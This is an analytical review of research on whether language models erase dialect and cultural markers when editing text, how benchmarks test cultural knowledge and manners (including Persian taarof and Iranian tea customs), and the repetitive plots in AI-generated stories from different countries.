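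The formula compares totals, so it can miss a swap. If a model deletes "do the needful" and adds a "kindly" that the writer never used, the rate is 0. A tester should match markers one by one and count additions separately. Additions matter because, according to *Generative AI and linguistic diversity in academic writing and publishing* (2026), models that imitate a less dominant variety of English tend to exaggerate its features.

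A simple text search can find fixed phrases but not a missing verb, as in the African American English "she fun". A model can look for such features, but its accuracy needs checking first. In *Evaluating Large Language Models on conversational African American English*, De Timmerman, Demeester and Lefever (2026) asked models to find five grammatical features in 100 interview excerpts. Gemini 2.5 Flash had an F1 score of 0.91 with reasoning on and instructions it had written itself. With reasoning off and standard instructions, it scored 0.62, and about half of the features it reported were not there. GPT-4.1 mini did about as badly.

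The Semantic Preservation Score (SPS) is the embedding similarity between the draft and the edited version. It is almost no help in checking whether an edit keeps the writer's markers. *The Dialect Tax* (Yang, 2026) compared standard American sentences with versions that a program had converted into Indian, Singaporean and other Englishes, and every variety scored above 0.98. Tweets in African American English scored 0.92 against standard rewrites by people, while unrelated texts averaged 0.41. The score can also miss a small but serious error, such as a changed date, so the tester should check names, numbers and requests directly.

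### Indian, Singaporean and Nigerian markers

Navneet and colleagues applied both scores to 1,490 emails, social media posts and news articles. They classed 601 as Indian English, 261 as Singaporean, 89 as Nigerian and, for comparison, 539 as American. Their list of 108 markers matched 624 places in these texts.

Five small open-weight models (Mistral-7B, Apertus-8B, DeepHat-7B, MiMo-7B and Qwen3-8B) edited every text in response to three different requests, producing 22,350 edited texts. The baseline request was to make the text "more professional & grammatically correct", the neutral one was to improve its clarity and grammar, and the third added an instruction to preserve "cultural voice & regional expressions". DeepHat is designed for cybersecurity, so few people would choose it for editing.

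The table shows what happened to the markers under the baseline request.

| Type of marker | Example of a change | Markers | Erased |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politeness and relationships | "Respected Sir" to "Hello" | 198 | 71.5% |
| Grammar | "discuss about" to "discuss" | 166 | 56.3% |
| Vocabulary | "do the needful" to "take necessary action" | 260 | 37.1% |
| All | | 624 | 53.1% |

Politeness markers were almost twice as likely to disappear as vocabulary. Navneet and colleagues had predicted this, arguing that a model can keep a sentence's meaning without keeping the relationship it expresses. But the exact gap depends on how they sorted the markers. They counted "do the needful" as vocabulary, but also describe it as expressing obligation within a hierarchy. The request to make the text more professional and grammatical probably contributed too, because it gives a model some reason to delete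 a casual "lah" or the "about" in "discuss about".

### Why the study reports both 10% and 53%

Navneet and colleagues report a headline average erasure rate of 10.26%, far below the 53.1% in the table. The headline figure covers all three requests and the table only the baseline, but this explains little of the gap, because the baseline average alone was 11.56%.

Most of the gap seems to come from texts that had no markers to erase. The 624 markers could appear in at most 624 texts, so at least 866 of the 1,490 texts had none. Navneet and colleagues write that they selected only texts with a marker and excluded texts without one from the erasure rate. But they report 7,450 results for each request, which is 1,490 texts times five models, so they appear to have counted the texts without markers as perfectly preserved.

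Suppose a model edits ten drafts, two of which contain one marker each, and deletes one of the two markers. It has erased 50% of the markers, but the average erasure rate over all ten drafts is only 10%, because the eight drafts without markers count as zero. The 50% figure is the relevant one for a writer who uses markers. Under the baseline request, about half of the markers disappeared.

The same problem makes the comparison between models hard to interpret. Qwen3-8B had the lowest average erasure rate, 3.5%, but also the worst meaning score, 0.589. Mistral-7B had the highest erasure rate, 20.5%, and the best meaning score, 0.857. The other three models fell in between, and those with higher erasure rates also had higher meaning scores. This may be because some models did more than edit. If a model repeated the draft and then discussed it, all the markers would survive but the meaning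 score would fall. A developer who chose Qwen3-8B for its low erasure rate might therefore get a poor editor.

Navneet and colleagues call the trade-off between identity and clarity "a myth", because a text's erasure rate explained only 6.1% of the variation in its score for meaning. Texts without markers weaken that evidence, because their erasure rate stays at zero even if their meaning changes.

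The researchers had a language model check whether markers survived, and it agreed with their automatic count 89% of the time. This supports the count, but no speakers of the three varieties judged the edited texts, so the results don't show whether an Indian reader would still find the email respectful.

### When the word stays but the deference goes

Navneet and colleagues use the term false preservation for an edit that keeps a marker but loses its social function. Suppose Anita writes:

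> I know the month-end is busy, but I would be grateful if you could kindly consider my leave for 12 March.

The model returns:

> Kindly approve my leave for 12 March.

The edit keeps "kindly", so the erasure rate is 0, and the email still asks for leave on the same day. But Anita is now instructing her superior instead of asking for a favour.

With Mistral-7B, false preservation rose from 8% under the baseline request to 23% when the researchers asked for preservation. These figures are rough and don't include speakers' judgements, but they suggest that some of the apparent improvement was cosmetic, since a model told to keep regional expressions can comply by keeping only the surface wording.

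To catch this, a tester has to measure social meaning directly. Chen and Chen (2026), in *LLM Polishing as Dynamic Range Compression of Social Signals*, did so for politeness and several other signals. They started with messages that people had already rated, then trained a model to estimate the ratings from the text. Their measure of how much of a signal survives is

$$\text{retention} = \frac{\text{corr}(r_{\text{polished}}, s)}{\text{corr}(r_{\text{original}}, s)}$$

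where *s* is the human rating of the original message and *r* is the trained model's estimate from the polished or original text. When Llama-3.1-8B polished the messages, the correlation for politeness fell from 0.575 to 0.387, a retention of 67%. Retention for topic was 98%. Qwen3-14B, which made far fewer changes, kept 97% of the politeness signal.

Much of the loss came from rude messages that became more polite, so the result does not show that polishing removes deference from respectful letters. Researchers could still use the method to test for that by asking Indian readers to rate how deferential each draft and its edited version sound. They would need to compare average ratings as well as retention, because if a model made every letter less deferential by the same amount, the letters would stay in the same order and retention would be 100%.

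### Ways to reduce erasure

Navneet and colleagues' preservation request cut the average erasure rate by 29%, from 11.56% to 8.21%. Texts without markers lower both averages by the same proportion, so they don't affect the 29% figure. If the marker-level rate also fell by 29%, the models would still erase about 38% of markers.

The neutral request reduced erasure by 19%, and adding the words about cultural voice and regional expressions reduced it by another 12%. Much of the benefit therefore came from no longer asking the model to sound "more professional". A writing tool could get that benefit by changing the label on a button.

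Narrow requests also limit how much a model changes. In Chen and Chen's tests, asking only for corrections to grammar, spelling and punctuation changed 3 to 6% of a message's words and word fragments, whereas a general request to polish led Llama-3.1-8B to change 36%. But *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* found that even grammar-only requests could make text more formal and impersonal, according to van Nuenen's *Voice Under Revision* (2026).

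Developers can also change how a tool produces its text. Navneet and colleagues tried two methods:

- In constrained decoding, the tool tags the markers in the draft and makes the model copy them as it writes. This cut erasure by 47% on a subset of 200 texts, with scores for meaning within 2% of the baseline. Strict copying should have saved nearly every marker, so the constraints may have been loose.
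- In reranking, the model writes five versions and the tool picks the one with the highest value of SPS − 0.3 × IER. A version that scores 0.90 for meaning but loses every marker gets 0.60, while one that scores 0.80 and keeps them all gets 0.80 and wins. This cut erasure by 31%.

Reranking requires generating five times as much text but works with a commercial model that the developer cannot modify. Reranking and constrained decoding both protect only the markers on the list, and neither can prevent false preservation. Constrained decoding could make it more common by forcing "kindly" into a sentence that no longer sounds deferential.

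### Current commercial models

Navneet and colleagues did not test commercial models. The closest evidence on those models comes from van Nuenen, who in March 2026 had GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro revise 300 personal stories. He measured 13 features of style, none of them specific to a variety of English.

All three models changed all 13 features in the same direction. Contractions and first-person pronouns became rarer, words became longer, and the share of stories with at least one dash rose from 26% to 72%. GPT-5.4 changed the stories least and Gemini most. Asking the models to preserve "the author's voice and emotional tone" reduced the average change by 32%, but the changes were still mostly in the same direction.

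The request reduced additions, such as extra emotional words, more than it reduced most removals. Edits largely stopped removing contractions, but they still removed first-person pronouns and function words (small words such as "the" and "of") almost as much as before. This is discouraging for cultural markers, which edits mainly remove or replace.

Most other recent work concerns African American English. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) gave six open-weight models a choice of continuations for real tweets. After "But I ain't doing no dishes", five preferred "I'm going to stay in my room" to "Imma stay in my room". Across the collection, all six tended to prefer standard English even when the tweet was in dialect. This preference was strongest with double negatives such as "ain't nobody".

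Recognising a dialect does not seem to prevent this. In De Timmerman and colleagues' study, Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning was best at finding features of African American English, but used the fewest when it continued the conversation.

Dialect can also affect the quality of an answer. Yang found that models as recent as GPT-5.5 reasoned less accurately when the question was in African American English. According to the German broadcaster DW, Amazon's shopping assistant Rufus gave vague or incorrect answers to people writing in the dialect. Writers who notice this have a practical reason to drop their own conventions before an editor sees the text.

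### Do reward models penalise dialect?

A reward model predicts how much people would like a reply, and developers often use its scores in post-training. If reward models give dialect lower scores, language models trained on those scores could learn to write standard English instead.

Mire and colleagues tested 17 reward models on pairs of texts with the same content. When a program had converted standard English into African American English, all 17 preferred the standard version on average. When a prompt was in African American English, they also preferred replies in standard English. But when people had written both versions, six preferred the standard text, nine preferred the African American English text and two showed no clear preference.

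The second result casts doubt on the first. In earlier tests of part of the conversion method, readers rated its output only 3.01 out of 5 for naturalness, so the reward models may have been penalising unnatural sentences. The human-written texts were mostly tweets, which reward models don't usually score, so the comparison using them isn't decisive either.

Yang's ten reward models were similarly inconsistent. On average, they gave higher scores when questions about algorithms were in standard English and when questions about logic and planning were in African American English, though all the differences were small. Reward models may contribute to the loss of dialect in some cases, but the evidence doesn't support the claim that they generally score dialect lower.

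### When writers want their markers removed

Some writers ask for an edit because they want to sound less local. "Do the needful" is ordinary in Indian English, but Grammarly, which sells an editing tool, warns that it may sound strange to American and British readers. Anita might keep the phrase when writing to Mr Sharma but drop it when writing to Ms Vogel in Hamburg.

Preferences also vary within a community. *My LLM might Mimic AAE* (2025) reports a survey of 104 Black Americans, whose preferred language variety for an AI tool varied across seven situations. Black participants in *Should AI Mimic People?* (2025) were frustrated when writing tools didn't understand their dialect. But De Timmerman and colleagues cite a study in which speakers of African American English rated chatbots less favourably the more dialect the chatbots used. An editor should therefore keep a writer's dialect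 but not adopt it itself.

Navneet and colleagues recommend preserving markers by default and offering a "keep my phrasing" option. The default is sensible, but preserving everything silently can also fail a writer who doesn't know that a phrase will confuse the reader. An editor can leave the markers in place and point out any that might cause trouble. If Anita drafted an email to Ms Vogel, the note might read:

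> I left "I will revert by Monday" as you wrote it, but Ms Vogel may not know that "revert" means "reply" here. Shall I change it?

The note explains the likely misunderstanding without calling Anita's English wrong. If she agrees, the tool could remember the choice for Ms Vogel but should not rewrite her letters to Mr Sharma.

A developer can test this choice by having the model edit the same drafts twice, once asking it to keep the writer's phrasing and once asking for international English. The first version should keep nearly all the markers. The second should replace those that an outside reader might misunderstand, without changing what the writer is asking for. If the two versions are almost the same, the option isn't working.

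## Testing whether a model applies norms and manners

When a model has to follow a norm by itself, there is no draft to compare its reply with, so the tester needs to know what people in that culture would expect. Tests of this kind differ in how much they demand of the model. In Iran, for example, a guest usually declines the first offer of tea out of politeness. These invented questions test that norm at three levels:

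| Level | Question | Good answer |
|---|---|---|
| Recalling a fact | What does a guest in Iran usually do when a host first offers tea? | Declines politely |
| Judging a scene | In Shiraz, Leila offers her new neighbour tea, and he says "Yes, please" at once. Is that good manners there? | Not quite, because he should have declined first |
| Behaving properly | You are visiting my home in Shiraz. I say, "Would you like some tea?" | "Please don't go to any trouble." |

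The last question doesn't mention manners, so the model has to notice that a norm applies, recall it and phrase its reply to fit. Anita's requests are similar, since she asks for a letter rather than a description of Indian office etiquette.

### Recalling a fact

*CulturalBench* (Chiu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) tests cultural knowledge with 1,696 questions covering 45 countries and regions. The researchers asked people to describe customs from their own experience, such as Singaporeans reserving seats with a packet of tissues. A model helped turn each custom into a question with four options, and five people from the country or region answered it. The researchers kept only the questions on which at least four of the five agreed.

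In the easy version, the model picks one option. The best model, OpenAI's o1, scored 89.6%, close to the human score of 92.4%. But multiple choice makes guessing easy. A simple program that ignored the question and chose the option whose embedding was closest to the country's name scored 40%, compared with 25% for random guessing.

In the hard version, the model judges each option true or false separately and gets credit only if all four judgements are right. Here o1 scored 61.4%, while the researchers again give 92.4% for people. Some of o1's drop is simple arithmetic. If a model judges each option correctly with probability *a*, and its mistakes are independent, its score is

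$$a^4 = 0.614, \quad \text{so} \quad a \approx 0.885$$

A model that judges 89% of single options correctly would therefore get the same low score. The human figure also needs to be interpreted with some care, because the researchers had removed the questions on which people disagreed.

On the hard version, the models did much worse on questions with several right answers, such as which utensils Chinese people usually use, where a spoon may be right as well as chopsticks. They averaged 20.9% on these questions, compared with 49.6% on questions with a single right answer. The gap for people was only 6.1 points.

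*BLEnD* (Myung, Lee and colleagues, 2024) focuses on routines that people seldom write about, such as what preschool children eat as a snack. The researchers asked people in 16 countries and regions the same 500 questions. In the short-answer format, a model writes its own answer, which counts as right if any of about five local respondents gave the same one. In the multiple-choice format, the wrong options are answers from other countries. On short answers, the 16 models averaged 79% for the United States in English and 12% for Ethiopia in Amharic.

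The newest scores come from *SemEval-2026 Task 7* (Ousidhoum, Myung and colleagues, 2026), a competition that extended BLEnD to 17 more pairs of languages and places. On the new data, GPT-4.1 got 92.7% of the multiple-choice questions right but only 59.5% of the short answers. The best short-answer team gave GPT-5.2 a searchable store of cultural facts and only matched that 59.5%. The two formats did not cover exactly the same places, but the 33-point gap is too large for that to explain much of it. A developer who sees a score above 90% on a cultural test should therefore check the question format first.

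The short-answer scores are probably too low because a program marked the answers by matching words. When one team had people check its Persian answers, the checkers scored them 18 points higher than the program did. The organisers chose strict matching because a similar answer can still be wrong, for example if a model says that people eat cake for breakfast when they eat croissants. They also thought it plausible that developers had trained Gemini and GPT-5 on the original BLEnD, because some teams got perfect scores on the old Chinese questions.

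Models released in 2026 are still improving at recall. *PUMA* (2026) tests them on pictures and documents from Poland. Claude Fable 5 scored 85 on pictures about geography and the environment, 76 on history and culture, and 62 on contemporary life. The earlier Claude Opus 4.7 scored 62, 62 and 36. Contemporary life was the hardest of these subjects for both models, which fits Myung and colleagues' view that everyday knowledge is hard to find in written sources.

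Models may also recall norms less accurately than other facts. In *TARAZ*, Iranmanesh, Davoudi and colleagues (2026) asked 15 models for short answers in Persian. With GPT-5 as the judge, Claude Opus 4.1 got 81.6% of BLEnD's everyday questions right but only 42.1% of questions about Iranian social norms, such as what people do in a bazaar (haggle). GPT-5 itself scored 71.9% and 41.7%, but DeepSeek-V3's two scores were almost equal. The norm questions also had only one acceptable answer each, compared with an average of 3.7 for the everyday questions, so a sensible answer about a norm was more likely to be marked wrong.

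Iranmanesh and colleagues prefer a score based on embedding similarity, which gives higher figures than GPT-5's verdicts. On the norm questions, it is exactly five points higher for 14 of the 15 models. Two independent scoring methods would hardly ever produce that pattern, so GPT-5's verdicts are safer to use.

A pass at this level shows that a model can state a fact when asked. A model usually needs this ability to follow a norm, although it can follow one by luck if its ordinary style happens to fit. The ability isn't enough on its own, as the CAPRI experiments showed with temperatures and other units.

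### Do models know that cuisines have neighbours?

A model can get many separate facts right and still miss how cultures are related. A news article from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence in Abu Dhabi, MBZUAI's *Why every language model struggles with the same culture questions* (2026), describes a study of this problem. The researchers asked eight models the same questions about 170 countries, on nine subjects. From the probabilities that a model gave to each possible answer, they worked out which countries it treated as similar. They then measured how many distinct patterns of answers there were and how far countries shared them:

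- House numbers follow a few patterns that most countries share.
- Religion also has a few main patterns, but they divide countries into separate blocks.
- Currency has many patterns and little overlap.
- Food has many patterns too, but groups of countries share ingredients and ways of cooking.

All eight models treated food as if it were as specific to each country as currency. Such a model might identify pierogi as Polish and varenyky as Ukrainian but fail to connect the two, though they are much the same dumpling.

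The researchers compared the models with 80 people from 16 regions of the world, who ranked the nine subjects by how much they expected answers to vary between countries. The contrast between people and models is less sharp than it sounds, because although people put convenience foods near the common end, they put national dishes near the country-specific end, along with currency. MBZUAI also reports that GPT-2, a very old model, always treated countries as alike. If GPT-2 was one of the eight models, that is hard to reconcile with the claim that all eight treated food like currency.

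Newer and larger models provide stronger evidence. *CulturalMenuBench* (2026) tests whether models can identify a cuisine. GPT-5 was right 57.1% of the time and Claude 4.6 56.1%, compared with 25% for random guessing. If the models had learned which cuisines are related, they should have confused related cuisines most often. But only 17.9% of GPT-5's mistakes were within the right family of cuisines, close to the 18.1% expected by chance. The other models showed no clear pattern either.

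The Abu Dhabi study also tried to connect this kind of knowledge with behaviour. In 1,200 conversations, six models recommended recipes to a simulated user whose profile came from a real volunteer. The Llama models, which had done well on the similarity test, asked better questions and suggested more suitable recipes. The knowledge may have helped them choose between recipes, but when seven of the volunteers read some of the conversations, they found the recipes repetitive and full of clichés.

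### Judging a scene

Rao, Yerukola and colleagues (2025), in *NormAd*, moved from facts to situations. Their test has about 2,600 short scenes involving etiquette from 75 countries, and the model says whether a character's behaviour is acceptable there. The researchers varied how much help the model got. Take an invented scene in which a man accepts a visitor's business card with one hand and puts it straight into his pocket. The model might get one of these pieces of context:

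- The country: Japan.
- The country and a general value: people show respect by taking care over formal exchanges.
- The rule itself: take a business card with both hands and look at it before putting it away.

Even when given the rule, the best models scored below 82%, while people scored over 95%. Given only the country and general values, the models scored below 60%, while people still scored above 90%.

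The comparison helps a developer find the cause of a failure. A model that fails even when given the rule has trouble applying norms. If it succeeds with the rule but fails when given only the country's name, it either does not know the norm or cannot use it. The models in this study date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones are probably better at applying a rule they have just read, so the country-only scores are more useful to measure again.

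Rao and colleagues also found that models were better at recognising acceptable behaviour than unacceptable behaviour. Sakhaeirad, Ma'manpoosh and Hemmat (2026), in *Unmasking the Factual-Conceptual Gap in Persian Language Models*, examined this more closely with DivanBench, a test of 81 Persian customs and superstitions. For each custom, they wrote one scene where someone follows it and another where someone breaks it. For instance, a person stands up when elders arrive in one scene and stays seated for comfort in the other. The table shows four of the seven small open-weight models they tested and adds the average of each model's two scores.

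| Model | Accepts proper behaviour | Rejects violations | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma3-12B | 92% | 31% | 61.5% |
| Dorna2-8B | 91% | 30% | 60.5% |
| Qwen2-7B | 84% | 19% | 51.5% |
| Llama3.1-8B | 63% | 73% | 68% |

A model that approved of everything would average 50%, and Qwen2-7B scored barely higher. If the test had included only proper behaviour, Gemma3-12B would have ranked first of these four models and Llama3.1-8B last, but Llama ranks first when scenes that break a norm are included. A test of manners should therefore pair every acceptable scene with a matching one in which someone breaks the norm.

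DivanBench also has multiple-choice questions. The seven models averaged 76.7% on the factual questions and 55.4% on those that described a scene. Models that did better on the factual questions also tended to do better on the scenes. Sakhaeirad and colleagues take the 21-point gap as evidence that models know facts without being able to apply them, but missing knowledge may explain some of it. In one scene, a mother forbids her feverish son to eat melon. The right answer is that traditional Persian medicine classes melon as a "cold" food, and a model that has never learned this will fail however well it reasons.

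A model that passes a test on paired scenes can recognise a breach when someone points to the behaviour and asks about it, but it may not notice the same breach in conversation, where nobody prompts it to look.

### Rating emotions in English and Spanish

Some norms concern how openly people show their feelings. Psychologists call emotions "socially engaging" if they strengthen ties with others, as friendliness and guilt do, and "socially disengaging" if they express individuality, as pride and anger do. In a study of 598 people, Latin Americans reported expressing engaging emotions more strongly than disengaging ones, and European Americans reported the reverse.

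Bhattacharyya, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Expressing Social Emotions*, gave the same questionnaire to six models, including Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek R1 and GPT-4o mini. Each model answered as a person from the United States, Mexico or Chile and rated 12 emotions in four everyday situations on a six-point scale. The researchers asked every question 190 times.

All six models attributed stronger engaging emotions than disengaging ones to European Americans, the opposite of what people had reported. A shortage of data is unlikely to explain this, since text about Americans is plentiful. Bhattacharyya and colleagues suggest that training models to please users may have made their answers too friendly. If so, a model's default manner may resemble a cheerful assistant's more than that of any actual group of Americans.

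The models' answers also varied much less than people's. American participants used the equivalent of 4.9 equally common ratings, by the same entropy calculation used for CROQ's countries, compared with 2.8 for the models playing Americans.

In the main experiment, the models answered in Spanish when playing Mexicans and Chileans, to match the human study. The researchers then repeated those questions in English. Models gained a point for each human pattern they reproduced and lost one for each they reversed. Every model scored one to four points higher in English. The researchers conclude that the models have better knowledge of Latin American culture in English than in Spanish.

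A simpler possible explanation is that the model tends to choose lower numbers in Spanish. The American persona always answered in English, so the original comparison set Spanish ratings against English ones. Lower numbers in Spanish would make Latin Americans look less expressive, and switching the Latin American personas to English would correct this even without better knowledge of Chileans. This would also explain why the switch changed only comparisons between the two groups, such as which is more expressive overall, and not the patterns within each group. Asking the American persona in Spanish as well would show which explanation is right.

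The form of the question also mattered. When the researchers asked directly which group would show an emotion more strongly, four of the six models usually chose Latin Americans, as the human results suggest they should. Only two had shown that difference when rating the groups separately. But asking for a direct choice corrected the American persona's excessive friendliness only in Gemini.

### Behaving properly in conversation

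Taarof is a Persian system of ritual politeness in which people make offers they may not mean literally and decline things they may want. *We Politely Insist* (Sadr, Heidariasl and colleagues, 2025) tests language models on taarof with 450 role-play scenes. Taarof is expected in 70% of the scenes and would be out of place in the rest.

In one test scene, an Iranian taxi driver reaches the end of a ride and says "Be my guest this time." Iranians would hear the offer as a courtesy, part of the custom called taarof, and expect the passenger to insist on paying. The test gives the model the setting, the two roles and the driver's words, without mentioning taarof, and asks it to reply as the passenger. The model fails if it accepts with "That's very kind, thank you so much!" A good reply is "No, I couldn't possibly. Please, let me pay for your service." GPT-4 compares the reply with a written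 statement of what Iranians expect and marks it right or wrong. Its verdicts matched people's on 94% of a sample of 50 replies.

In a cinema scene, a friend offers to buy the popcorn because the other person paid last time. Llama 3 mistakenly accepted, replying "Ah, thank you, bruv. I'll get the drinks then." That would be fine in London, but an Iranian in the same position would be expected to insist on paying.

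The researchers also gave 30 scenes to 33 people, 11 in each of three groups. (Heritage speakers are people with a family connection to the language.)

| | Taarof expected | Taarof out of place |
|---|---|---|
| Native Persian speakers | 81.8% | 90.9% |
| Heritage speakers | 60.0% | 87.3% |
| Non-Iranians | 42.3% | 81.8% |
| Five models | 34–42% | 76–93% |

The models behaved much like foreigners who had never learned the custom. Their good scores in the right-hand column are weak evidence of skill, because a model that always took people literally would also score well there. Test reports should give the scores in the two columns separately.

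An ordinary politeness test would not have found the problem either. A standard classifier rated about 84% of Llama 3's replies as polite or somewhat polite, but when the situation called for taarof, only 42% of its replies met Iranian expectations. Anita's "Hi Rakesh" letter is also polite by general standards but doesn't meet the expectations of its culture.

Switching the scenes from English to Persian raised DeepSeek V3's score from 36.6% to 68.6% and GPT-4o's by 33 points. Removing "in Iran" from the English version hardly affected the larger models. The language of the request therefore helped more than naming the country, which is the reverse of the explicit–implicit localisation gap. The larger models evidently had some knowledge of taarof that English requests did not bring out.

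This result also conflicts with the finding about Latin American emotions. On BLEnD, GPT-4.1 answered questions about France better in French than in English (78.6% against 67.4%), but questions about Ireland much worse in Irish than in English (41% against 60%). There seems to be no general rule about which language works best, so developers have to test the languages their users write in.

A model can give a correct reply for the wrong reason. In a restaurant scene, a woman offers to pay and GPT-4o, playing her friend, insists on paying, as taarof requires. But it explains that "it's customary in our culture for the man to cover the meal". Taarof applies here whatever the friends' gender, and nobody had told the model that its character was a man. GPT-4o did better overall when the other person was a woman (43.6%) than when it was a man (30.9%), and stereotypes like this one may partly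 explain the difference.

The test also ends after a single reply, so the model never has to manage a whole exchange. According to Sakhaeirad and colleagues, a Persian guest refuses food twice and accepts the third offer. A model that had only learned to refuse would pass many of the scenes, even though it would wrongly refuse the third offer too. Some scenes guard against this by describing earlier offers. In one, a host has already offered chocolate several times and says "I won't take no for an answer", so the guest should take a piece.

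*Progressing beyond Art Masterpieces or Touristic Clichés* (2026) objects that taarof is too narrow a subject for assessing how well a model fits a culture in general. A model could indeed master taarof while knowing nothing else about Iran. But the narrow subject let Sadr and colleagues say in advance what a good reply would do, which is much harder for manners in general.

*Cultural Adaptation within Repeated Social Interactions* (Liu, Reichart and Korhonen, 2026) tests longer conversations, using 1,264 scenes set in China, France, Japan, New Zealand and Saudi Arabia. A large model plays a local person who never explains the norms. The model under test has a goal, such as getting the other person to agree to something, and cannot reach it without following the norm. After at most four turns, a judge scores the tested model's manners as −1, 0 or 1. The same scenes can then repeat, to test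 whether the model has learned from the first meeting. Keeping notes on earlier meetings generally helped.

This test is the closest of these to real social life, but no real local takes part. The same large model plays the local and judges the conversation, so a mistaken idea of how a Saudi host would react could affect both the role-play and the judgment. The researchers did ask people from the five cultures to check 100 scenes, and these reviewers found 96% plausible and 90% free of stereotypes.

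Tests of conduct have also fallen behind the models. The five models in the taarof study date from 2024. The newer conversation test includes Gemma 4 models but covers only small models. Claude Fable 5 may be far better at taarof than GPT-4o was, but its good scores on Polish pictures are no evidence either way.

### How an answer is framed

A correct and polite answer can still be worded inappropriately. If Anita asks what guests give at a wedding in Jaipur, the model could answer "We usually give cash", "Indians give cash" or "Many guests give cash". All three give the same advice, but in the first the model presents itself as an insider, and in the second it generalizes about more than a billion people.

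Pawar, Masud and colleagues (2026), in *Not What, But How*, built an audit called FRANZ to measure such differences. It examines four features of an answer:

- Whether it takes an insider's point of view.
- Whether it makes the model sound like a person, for example by expressing feelings or mentioning a personal history.
- Whether it generalises about a group.
- Whether it follows the conversational maxims of the philosopher Paul Grice, which ask speakers to be reliable, relevant and clear, and to say neither too much nor too little.

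FRANZ tests three small open-weight models on 376,350 questions from Reddit forums about seven countries. It does not check whether the answers are correct. Ministral was the most likely to write as an insider and the most likely to generalise. Gemma followed Grice's maxims best. Answers written from an insider's point of view were more likely to sound empathetic, though the strength of this link varied by country.

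Two Llama models labelled the answers. The smaller one, which labelled everything except generalisations, was also one of the three models that wrote the answers. Two people checked 150 answers for each feature. They agreed with nearly all the "does not generalise" labels but only 71% of the "generalises" labels, so the audit probably overcounts generalisations. For relevance, one checker agreed with the labels only 51% of the time. The comparison between Ministral and Gemma, neither of which judged its own answers, is therefore more reliable than any single percentage.

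The audit shows how a model tends to write, but not how it should write. "We" is right in a speech that Anita will give at her cousin's wedding, but when the model answers her question, "we" falsely implies that it belongs to the culture. GPT-4o's remark about "our culture" in the restaurant scene presents the model as an insider and also generalises about men. That reply would pass the taarof test, so a developer needs to check framing separately.

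### Testing one norm at every level

Most of these studies use different questions for different levels, which makes it hard to tell whether a model failed to apply a norm or never knew it. A better design puts the same norm into a factual question, a pair of scenes and a conversation, as in the tea example. The tester can then calculate

$$\text{application rate} = \frac{\text{norms recalled and followed}}{\text{norms recalled}}$$

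Suppose a model recalls 80 of 100 norms and follows 40 in conversation, including 36 of those it recalled. Its application rate is 36/80, or 45%. It followed the other four without having recalled them, perhaps because its usual style happened to fit.

The 44 norms the model recalled but did not follow deserve the closest look. If it also rejects violations of them in the paired scenes, it can recognise the kind of mistake it makes in conversation. Getting it to identify which norms apply before it replies may then help more than telling it the norm again. If it accepts the violations, it may have learned the norm's wording without learning what counts as breaking it. For the 20 norms it could not recall, supplying the missing information is most likely to help.

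## Judging stories, metaphors and symbols

If a model says that a guest in Shiraz should accept tea the first time it is offered, a tester can mark the answer wrong because it breaks a norm. Short stories have no such right answer, because a guest who accepts might be rude, lonely or just back from ten years in Canada, and any of these could make a good story.

Counting local details is not enough to judge a story, because a model can put local names and food into a plot from somewhere else. Writers everywhere borrow plots, so a borrowed plot, such as a detective story set in Lucknow, is not a fault in itself. The sign of a generic style is a pattern across many stories in which only the local details change with the country.

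### One plot for 236 countries

Rettberg and Wigers (2025), in *AI-generated stories favour stability over change*, found such a pattern in 11,800 stories by GPT-4o-mini. They sent the model requests such as "Write a 1500 word potential Norwegian story", 50 times for each of 236 countries and territories. (Without the word "potential", the model had often summarised existing novels.)

In the typical story, someone lives in or returns to a small town that is losing touch with its traditions, and revives it by organising a community event. In one story for Ghana, smartphones and the city have distracted the young people, so the protagonist holds a festival and teaches everyone the traditional dances. In the Norwegian stories, a girl with a name like Freya or Astrid meets a forest spirit, who warns her that people and nature are out of balance, and she often rallies the village. Twenty of the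 50 Norwegian stories are titled "The Whispering Pines", and 23 of the 50 American stories have titles that begin with "The Last Train".

Some of the Norwegian details are wrong. Freya is a very rare name in Norway today, and deep pine forests don't usually grow beside fjords. But correcting these details would not make the plot Norwegian. In the country's best-known folktales, Askeladden (the Ash Lad) leaves his family, beats his opponents with simple tricks, and wins the princess and half the kingdom, but he doesn't go back to revive his village.

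The plot also limits what a story can be about. In one Palestinian story, soldiers force villagers into a refugee camp. The villagers paint murals, people around the world support them, and a peace agreement lets them go home. Rettberg and Wigers suspect that harsher material is missing partly because developers' filtering and safety training removed it, and partly because the model tends to reproduce common patterns.

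The repeated titles are hard to dismiss, but nobody knows how many of the 11,800 stories share the plot. Rettberg and Wigers read the stories for four countries closely and sampled many others, but they did not count plots. Their prompt may also have encouraged nostalgia, because asking for "a Norwegian story" seems to call for something distinctively Norwegian. Forest spirits might appear less often if the prompt asked for a story about two sisters in Bergen who quarrel over a flat.

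Rettberg and Wigers had no matching set of human stories either, but they cite a *New York Times* analysis of 424 films from Hallmark, an American maker of sentimental television films. In 40% of them, the heroine returns to the small town where she grew up.

### The same proverb in two languages

Proverbs allow a more controlled test, because two cultures can teach the same lesson through different images. An Arabic proverb says that he who does not know a falcon will roast it. *Same Lesson, Different Story* (Alshaalan, Albaker and colleagues, 2026) pairs it with the English "You never miss the water till the well runs dry". Both are about failing to value something, but a falcon suggests prestige to Arab readers, and water has no such association for English readers.

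Alshaalan and colleagues collected 414 proverbs with counterparts across 15 languages. Four small open-weight models (versions of Llama, Mistral, Qwen and Phi) wrote a story of 120 to 200 words from each English or Arabic proverb, then another from its counterpart in a different language. This produced 6,346 pairs of stories. Embedding similarity within the pairs was generally high, at about 0.87 for Llama, although the characters and events often changed. The researchers conclude that the models kept the lesson but changed the story used to convey it.

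Their own examples cast doubt on the first half of that conclusion. The Arabic proverb that the dogs bark and the caravan moves on means that one should carry on regardless of critics. In the story from the Arabic version, Ahmed rescues a puppy in the desert, and it later protects his caravan. The moral is that unexpected companions can help us. In the story from the German version, Ahmed is a romance writer who keeps writing although he cannot be with a reader called Fatima. The German story is at least about persistence, but the Arabic one makes the dog a hero, whereas the dogs in the proverb are a nuisance.

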